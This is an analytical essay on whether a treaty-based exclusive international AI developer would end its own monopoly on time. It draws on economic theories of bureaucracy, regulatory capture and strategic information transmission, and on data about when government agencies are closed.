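# Would an Exclusive International AI Developer End Its Own Monopoly on Time? The Incentives of Its Leaders and Staff

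## What an exclusive AI consortium would be, and who might decide when its exclusivity ends

An exclusive AI consortium is a proposed international organization that would hold the sole legal right to develop artificial intelligence (AI) above a set level. Governments would found it by treaty, pool money and computing power in it, and forbid everyone else, including their own companies, from building comparable systems. No such organization exists. The proposals come from researchers who fear that companies and states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the work people do, will neglect safety to stay ahead. A single developer without rivals could slow down or stop without being overtaken.

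Discussions of joint AI research often take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent view of its form or purpose. An exclusive consortium, unlike an ordinary shared laboratory, has a legal monopoly. *Exclusivity* means the sole right to develop the AI it covers, together with the ban on everyone else that makes the right effective. *Opening* is the end of exclusivity, after which others may develop that AI under whatever rules then apply. Temporary exclusivity needs a *sunset condition* (the date or test that determines when it should end) and a *certifier* (the person or body that formally declares the condition met). The two most concrete proposals leave much of this unsettled.

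### MAGIC: a sole developer without an end date

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the simplest version of an exclusive AI consortium. MAGIC would run the only advanced AI facility in the world. Its signatories would outlaw training runs elsewhere above a fixed amount of computation, and the paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps in a run). Cloud-computing providers would have to block larger runs, and member states would restrict exports of advanced chips. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection.

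Researchers at the facility would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make them provably safe. If they succeeded, they would expand the models slowly. If they failed, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. MAGIC would develop general-purpose systems only once its earlier systems "are deemed to be sufficiently safe". Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would decide this. They mention a monitoring agency that would check whether MAGIC uses the best safety techniques, but do not give it this decision.

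They also state no sunset condition. The only change they plan would tighten the ban, since they expect MAGIC to lower the compute threshold as algorithms become more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a consortium that only wanted to hold the ban at a constant level of capability would have to cut its threshold about 240-fold in five years. Outsiders would see the ban reach ever smaller projects and would have trouble telling a technical correction from an expansion of the monopoly.

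A later paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), cites the MAGIC proposal and gives a rough end point for the restriction, which would last "until experts and policymakers are confident" that others can develop and deploy the most powerful systems safely. This is closer to a sunset condition, but it depends on the confidence of two large, undefined groups, and it leaves open whether MAGIC's own scientists would count among the experts.

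### "Intelsat for AGI": shares, votes and a deadline

The second proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is much more detailed. It is a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill with a plain-English draft treaty attached. He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network.

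The United States would hold 52% of the equity in the project. Eight other founding members (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", roughly those that refrain from frontier training of their own and from aggression against members. Other states, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Members would draw profits in proportion to their investment. The project would contract out development to one or more companies, for instance Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place.

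Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies and individuals get none. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote share. The main text of the note also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits this safeguard. Without that safeguard, if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares were counted, the US would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points counted, or about 67.5%, enough to make major decisions alone.

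The draft treaty describes itself as the basis of an interim arrangement. "Definitive arrangements" must follow no more than five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), justifies this by arguing that nobody today can design good institutions for a world with AGI, and that people will do better after more thought and with AI to help them.

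This is a deadline for a negotiation and not quite a sunset condition, because the members could make exclusivity permanent in the definitive arrangements. The draft also has no rule for what happens if the members fail to agree, so a deadlock might prolong the monopoly or dissolve it, depending on how lawyers read the word "interim".

The deadline also depends on when AGI arrives. The draft defines AGI demandingly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than humans at any level of expertise. An expert committee decides "if necessary" when AI has met that definition, which starts the clock, but nobody has an equivalent role in certifying the end of exclusivity. The draft does not specify who appoints the committee, who can convene it or what evidence the project must show it. If AI arguably met the definition in 2031, the definitive arrangements would be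 due by 2036. But if the committee waited until 2034 because AI still couldn't do a few kinds of work, the project would gain three years. The committee's timing would stop mattering only if AGI arrived in 2040 or later, since the 2045 deadline would then come first.

Exclusivity could also change without any declaration. Under the draft treaty, members may train models above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight, and the threshold "might vary over time", at the project's discretion. The higher the threshold, the fewer outside developers these conditions cover. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that raising a compute limit far enough amounts to ending the agreement that imposed it. The draft's list of major decisions includes releasing model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and amending the treaty, but not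 changing the threshold or approving an outside training run. A member could argue that a new threshold is an amendment. On the more natural reading, it is an ordinary decision, so the US could expand or restrict outside development by itself.

Forethought also considers a more troubling scenario, in which AGI improves itself so quickly that the project becomes far stronger than any government outside it. The project might then give power back, for example by publishing its models, "but that would be the project's choice". A sunset clause would likewise take effect only if the project chose to honour it. How likely this scenario is depends on how fast and how concentrated AI progress is at that point, which the note treats as unknown.

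### Newer proposals and the missing certifier

Much of the work published in 2026 has moved away from the idea of a sole developer. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti, one of the three people behind MAGIC, now calls for an international ban on AI far more capable than humans. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published a plan in July to delay such AI until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. The plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China, according to *Introducing Plan A*. OpenAI has backed a US-led global governance body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). That body would coordinate and oversee developers without replacing them.

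In other plans, a joint project is a way to end a ban. Scher and colleagues propose a halt to dangerous AI development, governed by an Executive Council whose first members are the US and China. They list several conditions that might justify lifting the halt: a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of success behind it, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. They leave the details open to debate. Most of these conditions call for judgement, and the US and China would have large commercial and military interests in the decision.

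Finke comes closest to naming a certifier. He recommends a five-year agreement to cap the computation used in AI training. Meanwhile, a new organization would draft the conditions for relaxing the cap and later determine whether the world has met them. The parties would have to accept the conditions; if they could not agree on any after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This design is interesting for a consortium because the organization judging the conditions would not develop AI itself. For a global development project, however, Finke would let the project itself decide when further restrictions should begin and end. No consortium proposal from 2026 appears to name a certifier for the end of exclusivity.

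The gap is less odd than it looks. Finke also surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and none of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is achieved. Their drafters mostly wrote rules for individual states that want to withdraw early.

### Late opening, early opening and self-certification

A certifier can end exclusivity too late, after its justification has gone (*late opening*), or too early, before others can safely develop such AI (*early opening*). The justification, according to Forethought, is that a monopoly allows a slowdown during the most rapid progress, gives a chance to ban particularly dangerous uses, and makes the model weights easier to protect from theft. Once other developers could manage all this under ordinary regulation, each further year of monopoly would be late opening,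 with harms including lost innovation and a prolonged concentration of power. Early opening would bring back the situation that Hausenloy and colleagues want to escape, in which competition favours developers who skip safety work.

*Self-certification* is an arrangement in which the certifier belongs to, is paid by or answers to the body whose position depends on the certification. It comes in degrees. The clearest case is a director who declares the sunset condition met, but an expert committee appointed by the project would also qualify, as would a vote of member states that get part of their income from the project's profits. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a risk-monitoring team, distinct from the people who manage the risks, estimate the probability of catastrophe at each development checkpoint. Separating functions in this way gives the team only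 limited independence, because it could contradict its colleagues but would still work for the same employer.

An outside certifier would have trouble getting evidence, because the consortium would hold nearly all of it. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments and sign non-disclosure agreements that carry prison sentences. Qualified outsiders would also be scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, and a sole developer would try to hire the best of them.

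### Who would hold which private stake

A *private stake* is what a decision-maker personally gains or loses from the declaration: pay, career, prestige, budget, equity or political credit. For a state, it is the gain or loss to that state rather than to the world as a whole. Finke expects pressure in both directions on any condition for relaxing limits on AI. Developers with money at stake would work to satisfy the condition regardless of its purpose, and some other actor might spend resources to keep the limits in place after safe development became possible.

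Events in 2026 made one of these stakes more pressing. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how US export controls forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's model Fable 5 and, as a side effect, cut off allied countries. Leicht reasons that if frontier AI matters as much as it seems to and the US stays this unpredictable, any sensible country would conclude that it needs its own frontier system. He disputes these premises himself but thinks the evidence for them is growing.

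The table lists the main stakes. The rules on recruitment, profit and votes come from the proposals, but the direction of each incentive is inferred from them.

| Who | What opening would change for them | Likely pull | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Loses the only lawful frontier programme and the standing that goes with it; may gain credit for a finished mission | Late | Neither proposal describes the post |
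| Researchers | Lose computing power that nobody else has; gain other possible employers, unless a non-compete clause bars them | Late or early, depending on the clause | Recruitment and exit terms in Hausenloy and colleagues |
| Safety staff | Lose influence over all frontier development at once; risk blame for an accident at a newcomer | Late | Separate monitoring team in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* |
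| Contractors | Lose publicly funded training runs and protection from rivals; may gain the right to sell what they built | Late, or early on favourable terms | Contracts and intellectual property rules in Forethought |
| Equity-holding states | Lose a share of monopoly profits and privileged access to advanced chips | Late, more so with a larger share | Equity and membership benefits in Forethought |
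| Members that want their own developers admitted | Gain a domestic industry and less dependence on the project | Early | Leicht on national AI; Finke on pressure to satisfy conditions |

Researchers' incentives depend on how long their non-compete clauses last. Hausenloy and colleagues would attract scientists with exclusive resources, cutting-edge research, reputation and funding, and would bar them from similar projects after they leave. The clause has little effect during exclusivity, when similar projects are illegal anyway, but it matters once exclusivity ends. If it is still in force then, scientists lose their privileged position and gain nothing in return. If it lapses on the same day, they become some of the most sought-after people in a new industry. The paper doesn't say how long the clause would last, so staff could lean towards ending exclusivity either late or early.

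Contractors might want exclusivity to end soon for themselves and later for their competitors. Under the draft treaty, the project can transfer its intellectual property to a private company by a two-thirds vote. A contractor that received it would enter the open market years ahead of anyone else.

The states' interests are harder to predict. The eight smaller founders would each hold less than 2% of the equity on average, so they would have little reason to defend a monopoly if the alternative is an AI industry at home. The US would have a far larger share of the profits, but it also has the companies most likely to win an open market, so it could favour either outcome. Forethought's case for American participation suggests that the US would at first favour keeping the monopoly, since it argues that the plan lets the US "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that it largely controls.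 A government that joined for that reason would lose that advantage by voting to open the market, and under the draft treaty the US could make every ordinary decision alone, very likely including the one on the threshold. Economists have formally modelled how far stakes of this kind distort what a certifier declares.

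## What economic theory predicts about a body that certifies its own end

A certifier who would lose a salary by ending exclusivity may still end it, because the public consequences matter more to them. Economic theory can help estimate how large a private stake must be to change the declaration, and whether the stakes in a consortium would probably encourage certifiers to end exclusivity or prolong it.

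### How far a small stake can move the decision

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that early opening costs society L = 90 and that one period of needless delay costs D = 10. Let p be the probability that opening now is safe. Opening now has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, because the loss occurs only if opening turns out to be unsafe. Waiting has an expected cost of pD, because the delay is needless only if opening would have been safe. Society should therefore open when

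p > L / (L + D) = 90 / 100 = 0.90.

The certifier feels only part of these costs. Let k be that share, which might come from conscience, reputation or personal exposure to an accident, and let n be what the certifier privately gains from one more period of exclusivity. Opening now costs this person k(1 − p)L + n and waiting costs kpD, so the threshold becomes

p > (L + n/k) / (L + D).

Since the formula divides n by k, a small stake has a large effect on someone who feels little of the public consequences.

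| Certifier | Share felt of early-opening costs | Share felt of delay costs | n | Opens when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private stake | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Small gain from exclusivity | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Larger gain from exclusivity | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | Never (1.05) |
| Gain from opening | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| No gain, but more blame for early opening | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.97 |

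With k = 0.01, a certifier who gains 0.10 or more per period from delay never opens, even when certain that opening is safe, because they personally feel a loss of only 0.10 from each period of delay. The same person would open regardless of the danger only if they gained 0.90 from opening, nine times as much. But a gain of only 0.20 from opening is enough to make them accept a risk of almost 30%.

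Fear of blame can have the same effect as a private gain. After an accident, investigators would look for the person who signed the declaration, but people harmed by delay might never learn what they missed. The certifier in the last row has no money at stake but feels 2% of the harm from early opening and only 0.5% of the harm from delay. The threshold is then (0.02 × 90) / (0.02 × 90 + 0.005 × 10), or about 0.97. If public anger turned against delay and the two shares were swapped, the threshold would fall to about 0.69.

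The example omits one good reason for caution. A certifier who waits can still open next year, but nobody could easily restore exclusivity once other developers had advanced models of their own, so society's threshold should probably be somewhat above 0.90. But the harm from delay accumulates, and nine needless periods do as much harm as one premature opening. The example also takes n as given, and theories of bureaucracy differ even on whether it is positive.

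### Larger budgets or better work

The economist William Niskanen presented a theory of public bureaus in 1968 and developed it into a book in 1971. He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary and prestige grow with it. The politicians who fund the bureau have little ability or incentive to judge whether its budget is too high. The head can therefore offer them a complete programme at a price, and they accept if the whole seems worth at least that much.

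This reasoning predicts that a monopoly will end very late. Suppose the first year of exclusivity is worth 10 to the member states, the second 9, the third 8 and so on, while every year costs them 6. They should stop after the fourth year, since the fifth only breaks even and every later year is a loss. But a director who could offer them nine years or nothing would get nine, because the gains from the early years exactly cover the losses from the later ones. The total budget would be 54 instead of 24.

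Niskanen's assumption that politicians are poorly informed fits the consortium, which would hold nearly all the evidence about its own work. His all-or-nothing offer is less realistic. If governments voted on the money each year, they would have reason to stop paying after the fourth year. Miller and Moe make a general version of this objection in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*. They argue that once a bureau and a legislature bargain, a budget-maximizing bureau does not necessarily produce too much, and that the central causes of government growth lie with the legislature. The historical evidence also counts against Niskanen, since studies have failed to confirm that departments gain staff and money over time, and in many countries the reverse has happened. Still, a consortium that could fund itself by selling access to its models would escape the annual vote, which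 would make his prediction more plausible for it than for an ordinary ministry.

The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want large budgets. In his bureau-shaping model, they prefer interesting work in small, elite agencies close to the centre of power. Large agencies bring many staff and many risks, so these officials are often glad to hand routine tasks to contractors or separate bodies. In *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, a later survey of the field, Dunleavy (2019) also faults the early models for assuming a "woefully uninformed" legislature.

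A director with such tastes would probably give up the duller parts of the monopoly first, such as inspecting data centres, and hold on to frontier research for as long as possible. The monopoly might then shrink but keep its most valuable part. The same director might welcome full opening, however, if it came with a post leading a small body that set standards for the new industry. Such a body would be close to heads of government and would no longer have to run a dangerous laboratory.

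Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, politicians and reform in Whitehall*, tested Dunleavy's model in Britain, where governments had moved much of the civil service's executive work into separate "Next Steps" agencies. They interviewed senior civil servants extensively and judged the model a significant advance on budget maximization, but flawed. For the consortium, its main weakness is that it is consistent with both early and late opening unless we already know what work the senior staff enjoy. However, a treaty could change one factor in the model, the jobs those staff would have the day after opening.

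### Income that stops and income that starts

Even an official who cares only about money could prefer either delay or haste, depending on the source of the income. A consortium that sells access to its models can charge monopoly prices because nobody else is allowed to offer anything comparable. Opening would bring in competitors and lower those prices, which is a reason to delay and makes n positive. Other income would start only on opening. A consortium might collect licence fees from the new developers, a contractor might begin to sell what it had built, and a member state might tax a domestic AI industry that the ban had prevented. Officials who expect such income have a reason to hurry, which makes n negative.

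An organization can have both kinds of income, and its incentive to open depends on the difference between them. Suppose a consortium earns 40 a year from exclusive sales and expects 25 a year in licence fees after opening. Opening would therefore reduce its income by 15 a year. If it expected fees of 60, it would gain 20, and its finance department might become impatient with the safety staff. The forecast could therefore be disputed, because whoever estimates future fees also influences how attractive opening looks.

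How much the monopoly's income influences the certifier depends on the rules for pay and profits. Forethought's draft treaty passes that income directly to the governments that would vote on major decisions. It would have much less influence on an official with a fixed salary and a guaranteed pension. Some influence would probably remain, since the official's colleagues and projects would still depend on the budget.

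### Keeping competitors out

Niskanen and Dunleavy wrote about officials, but an exclusive consortium would also be a producer. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, contrary to the view that governments impose it to protect the public.

Stigler asked why the American oil industry was given import quotas instead of a cash subsidy. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although half that sum in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. He reasoned that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered the business. He hypothesized more generally that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. His examples included airlines, where the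 Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though the freight they hauled grew and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

He also ran a statistical test. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways mainly over short distances. If the limits reflected private interests, states should have allowed heavier trucks where the average rail haul was longer and where many farmers owned trucks. Both patterns appeared in data from 48 states. Together with road quality, the two factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

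A consortium would receive its barrier to entry at its founding and would only need to keep it, which is usually easier than persuading a legislature to create one. Stigler's puzzle about cash also suggests that governments could not easily buy the consortium's consent to ending its exclusivity. If they offered its scientists a larger research budget in exchange, other laboratories would soon apply for the same money. Stigler argued that leading universities' share of federal research funds would shrink in the long run for this reason, since they had found no way to exclude other claimants. Unless the law reserved the compensation for the consortium, its scientists should expect to lose most of it.

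In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Sam Peltzman (1976) turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and found that the winning group cannot take everything. A larger transfer provokes more opposition, and quieting that opposition uses up resources. The resources used up by politics therefore limit both how much the winning group gains and how large it can be. Stigler had noticed something similar in oil import quotas, which equaled 11.4% of daily oil use for small refineries but only 3.8% for the largest. He attributed the difference to the political strength of small firms.

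This implies that the consortium would open late and make concessions along the way. As AI became more valuable, the companies and countries shut out by the ban would lose more and fight it harder. The consortium's allies might then exempt small developers, sell shares to hostile states or raise the compute threshold a little, each time conceding just enough to keep the main barrier. Observers might mistake these concessions for steps towards opening, although they would in fact delay it.

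Critics of Stigler and his followers usually object to their method, which is to deduce a law's true purpose from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that nearly every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always find some, regardless of who designed the rule or why. A rule's survival also proves little about its purpose, since it can last because of inertia, because procedures make change difficult or because the public likes it.

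Another objection to applying Stigler's theory to sunset conditions is that it has difficulty explaining the birth and death of regulation. An essay in ProMarket (2021) acknowledges this, and also that economists still lack a good theory of either. Stigler's examples show regulators keeping newcomers out while a regime is in force, but they don't show how such regimes end, which is the question for an exclusive AI developer.

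Peltzman has since moved to a milder position. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his view that rules which improve health or safety on balance can still favour large firms. Small innovators find it harder than established drug companies to pay for proof that a medicine works, and the compliance costs of American banking reform in 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Exclusivity might also end only partially. Governments could declare the market open under safety rules so expensive that only the consortium's former contractors could comply, and judging whether the expense was justified would take detailed knowledge of AI safety.

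### Withholding what governments need to know

Stigler's theory does not explain why governments would keep believing an interested party. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) centres on information. In the model, politicians rely on an agency to tell them about a firm that knows more than they do. The firm profits from their ignorance, so it has a reason to win over the agency and keep politicians ignorant.

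The most relevant result in *The politics of government decision-making* is that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, with inefficiency measured by the gap between what the industry knows and what the politicians know. A working-paper version with the same title contrasts this with the simpler idea that the group willing to pay most captures the regulator. Under the paper's account, a group that needs the facts to stay hidden may prevail over a richer group that needs them disclosed.

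Who benefits from missing evidence would depend on how the treaty words the sunset condition. If exclusivity continues until someone proves that opening is safe, missing evidence prolongs the monopoly. The consortium could delay opening by leaving a test unfinished, while companies that wanted to enter would have to provide evidence about systems they are not allowed to build. If exclusivity instead lapses on a fixed date unless someone proves that opening is dangerous, missing evidence favours companies that want to enter. A contractor that wanted to enter, and had learned of faults in the consortium's models by running them, would then have reason to stay quiet.

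Laffont and Tirole predict that governments will respond by reducing what interest groups have at stake, for example by giving the firm weak financial incentives. If a firm keeps little of what it earns or saves, it gains less by concealing information. For a consortium, this would mean a fixed budget instead of equity and profit shares. The consortium would then make less effort to control costs and would probably attract less private investment.

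This theory has little empirical support. Carpenter and Moss complain that the formal models in Laffont and Tirole's later book, and in similar work, lack empirical tests and have limited application to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. The reasoning about defaults is therefore best treated as something for treaty drafters to consider, since nobody has measured how large the effect is.

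### Three kinds of capture and a standard of proof

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now associate the article with the idea. Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's intent and action. This definition assumes that the regulator and the industry are separate. An exclusive consortium would be both, much like a self-regulatory organization (a body through which an industry polices itself) with a single member. Three different situations could therefore be called capture, and they need different remedies.

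*The consortium protects its own barrier to entry.* Here the consortium steers the governments that are supposed to control it. Its director might lobby member states to extend exclusivity, or lower the compute threshold further than advances in algorithms require. Stigler's theory describes this situation, which leads to late opening. An outside certifier would help only if they could get evidence without going through the consortium.

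*The certifying unit depends on operational staff for information.* Even honest and formally separate certifiers would need engineers to select the tests, run them and explain the results. The engineers could withhold information, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, but they could also influence the certifiers without hiding anything. Carpenter and Moss describe "cultural capture", a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, in which regulators absorb the assumptions and vocabulary of the people they regulate, perhaps without noticing. A unit surrounded by engineers who had seen many near-accidents might become too cautious, while one surrounded by optimists might end the monopoly too soon.

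*Outside firms or contractors press for opening.* Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules under industry pressure "corrosive capture", and they think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades concerns this kind rather than barriers to entry. Companies could use political donations, threats of lawsuits or the revolving door (jobs in industry for former officials). They could also agree on one message, because all excluded developers would gain from an end to the ban, whereas they would have trouble agreeing on any new barrier that protected some of them from the rest. This pressure leads to early opening. It could occur alongside the consortium's own efforts to delay, and the two might partly cancel out, but the resulting date could still be far from the right one.

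Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for showing that capture has occurred, and motive alone does not meet them. A claim needs an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be proved wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the special interest, and evidence that the interest group acted intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

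In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. The older such a commission gets, he wrote, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it contains only a prediction by an interested party, and that proving capture would still require evidence of what the commission did.

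The requirements would be hard to meet for a consortium. Suppose it refused to open in 2040. In terms of the example above, a certifier defending its budget might demand 95% confidence, and one afraid of blame might demand 97%. A disinterested certifier might apply the correct 90% threshold but have a lower estimate of p. All three would refuse, and they might give the same public explanation. Unless the treaty stated in advance what evidence would establish safety, nobody could later tell how far the decision had departed from the public interest.

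New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding for this reason, and notes that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss name airline regulation by the Civil Aeronautics Board as the closest American example, but even there they find it hard to prove that industry caused the outcome. Because their definition requires intent, it also excludes a likely failure in which certifiers gradually adopt their colleagues' outlook without anyone planning it, and opening might come years late. The strict standard is sensible for accusing an organization of wrongdoing, but drafters who want to prevent a bad decision can act on motive and opportunity alone.

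Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under *weak capture*, regulation serves the public less well than it should but better than no regulation would. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing the regime. A consortium that opened two years late after preventing a dangerous race might be only weakly captured. One that never opened would eventually do more harm than the race would have done, but the theories reviewed here give no way to predict when.

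### Capture in AI policy so far

Research on capture in AI policy concerns companies and national regulators. Wei, Ezell and colleagues brought the concept to the field in an interview study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argued that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, industry knows more than its regulators and a few organizations hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, most of whom, in AI, work for the dominant companies. An exclusive consortium would have all of these features to an unusual degree, because its founders would deliberately concentrate the knowledge and computing power.

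*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disagrees about where the danger lies, arguing that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for barriers against competitors. That record is weak evidence about a consortium, because those companies had no legal monopoly to lose. The paper also argues, more relevantly here, that advanced AI threatens the incomes of many established groups, among them teachers, lawyers, health-care providers and media companies, and that any of them might try to influence a central regulator. If a consortium released its systems slowly, such groups would have reason to support continued exclusivity even though they had no interest in building AI. Support for ending the monopoly late could therefore extend far beyond the consortium's own staff.

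Independent scientists could check the consortium's judgment, but many of them may also have a stake in the outcome. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a prominent proposal for basing AI policy on scientific evidence and found that five of its seventeen authors had for-profit affiliations that the proposal did not disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. One document cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that an outside panel judging the consortium might include people who would profit from the end of its monopoly.

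### When it makes sense to let insiders decide

There is a serious case for self-certification, despite the problems these theories identify. Insiders would know which tests the models had passed, which failures went unreported and how close an accident had come. Many would also have joined because they wanted AI to be safe, and such commitment raises k, the share of the public costs that they feel. In the example, a certifier with k = 0.01 and a private gain of 0.15 never opens. With k = 0.05 and the same gain, the threshold is 0.93, close to the ideal. But people devoted to preventing accidents may give more weight to the harm of opening too early than to the harm of delay, much like the certifier who fears blame.

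The natural compromise is to let insiders advise and governments decide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a biased expert can credibly convey in that position. The expert knows the facts and sends a message to a decision-maker, who then acts. Nobody can check the message, and sending it does not itself affect either party's payoff. The paper proves that the expert will reveal only a range in which the truth lies, and that the message becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences become more alike.

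Another illustration, this time with numbers, uses the standard form of the model from Wolitzky's lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2024). Suppose scientists learn how many more years of exclusivity are needed, and that beforehand any number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Governments want exactly that number, while the scientists want one year more. Each side measures harm by the square of the difference between the actual number of years and the number it wants.

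Precise reports cannot be credible. If governments believed them, scientists who knew that three years were needed would say four. Governments would expect this and subtract a year, so the scientists would say five. A coarse report can be credible because scientists could exaggerate only by a large amount. With a bias of one year, the most they can credibly report is whether the number is below or above three. Governments respond with the middle of the reported range, which is 1.5 or 6.5 years. Scientists who know that exactly three years are needed would like four, and both responses are 2.5 years away from that, so they gain nothing by misreporting. If their bias were only half a year, they could credibly report three ranges, with boundaries near 1.3 and 4.7 years. With a bias of 2.5 years or more, they could credibly report nothing about the number.

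Governments can then do better by handing scientists the decision than by asking for their advice. Scientists with a one-year bias who decide alone are always one year late, so their average squared error is 1. The error is about 3.1 if governments decide on the scientists' advice, and about 8.3 if they ignore the scientists and always choose five years. The information lost in advice adds more error than a known, moderate bias does. Unrestricted delegation becomes worse than ignoring the scientists only when their bias exceeds about 2.9 years.

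With a deadline, delegation works in a wider range of cases. If scientists are biased three years towards delay, their average squared error is 5.4 when they may choose any period up to seven years, compared with 9 when they have no limit. Insiders would decide when to open, but could not postpone opening indefinitely. If the certifier is inclined to open too early, a minimum period is the corresponding safeguard.

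In these figures, opening a year too early is as bad as opening a year too late, but in the example at the start, opening early was nine times as bad as a period of delay. If safety required ten years, the seven-year limit would force an opening three years early. The case for a rigid limit on insiders who lean towards caution therefore gets weaker as early opening gets more dangerous.

The model also assumes that the expert wants only somewhat more delay than the government does. If the expert prefers continued exclusivity whatever the facts, no message about a simple choice between opening and waiting can be informative in the model. The certifier with a gain of 0.15 in the table has such preferences. However, Wolitzky notes that an expert with a known bias in one direction can be believed when reporting the opposite extreme, so a director known to favour delay would be credible if they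 said no further exclusivity was needed.

Governments could also demand verifiable evidence instead of statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which an expert can lie without penalty from models of verifiable evidence, in which the expert can withhold information but cannot falsify it. A treaty could require the consortium to register every safety test before running it. Governments would then notice a missing result and could assume that it was inconvenient to the consortium. Or they could consult two teams. In a simple model that Wolitzky describes, two informed experts both tell the truth if disagreement leads to an outcome that both dislike. He warns that such an outcome may not exist in practice. Two teams with the same employer might also agree on their answer beforehand.

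Whether governments should delegate to the insiders, consult them or bypass them depends mainly on how biased the insiders are. None of these theories includes an estimate of that bias, and the insiders would have a strong incentive to understate it.

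## How often public bodies come to an end, and what keeps them going

If officials who want larger budgets usually got their way, as Niskanen's theory implies, governments would rarely close a public body, and scholars long believed that they rarely did. The best-known figures come from the political scientist Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found very few closures among American federal agencies. Later researchers used other samples and another definition of closure, and found many more.

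### Two counts of American agencies

Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 421 agencies in the two groups, only 27 had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 had ended before 1998. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his paper.

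Kaufman's method could not detect short-lived agencies. One founded in 1930 and abolished in 1950, for example, appears in neither of his groups. His total of 421 also includes agencies founded after 1923 and still running in 1973, which could not have counted as closures. About 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 were gone by 1973, compared with 6% of the total. Lewis adds that Kaufman looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer from closure than independent ones.

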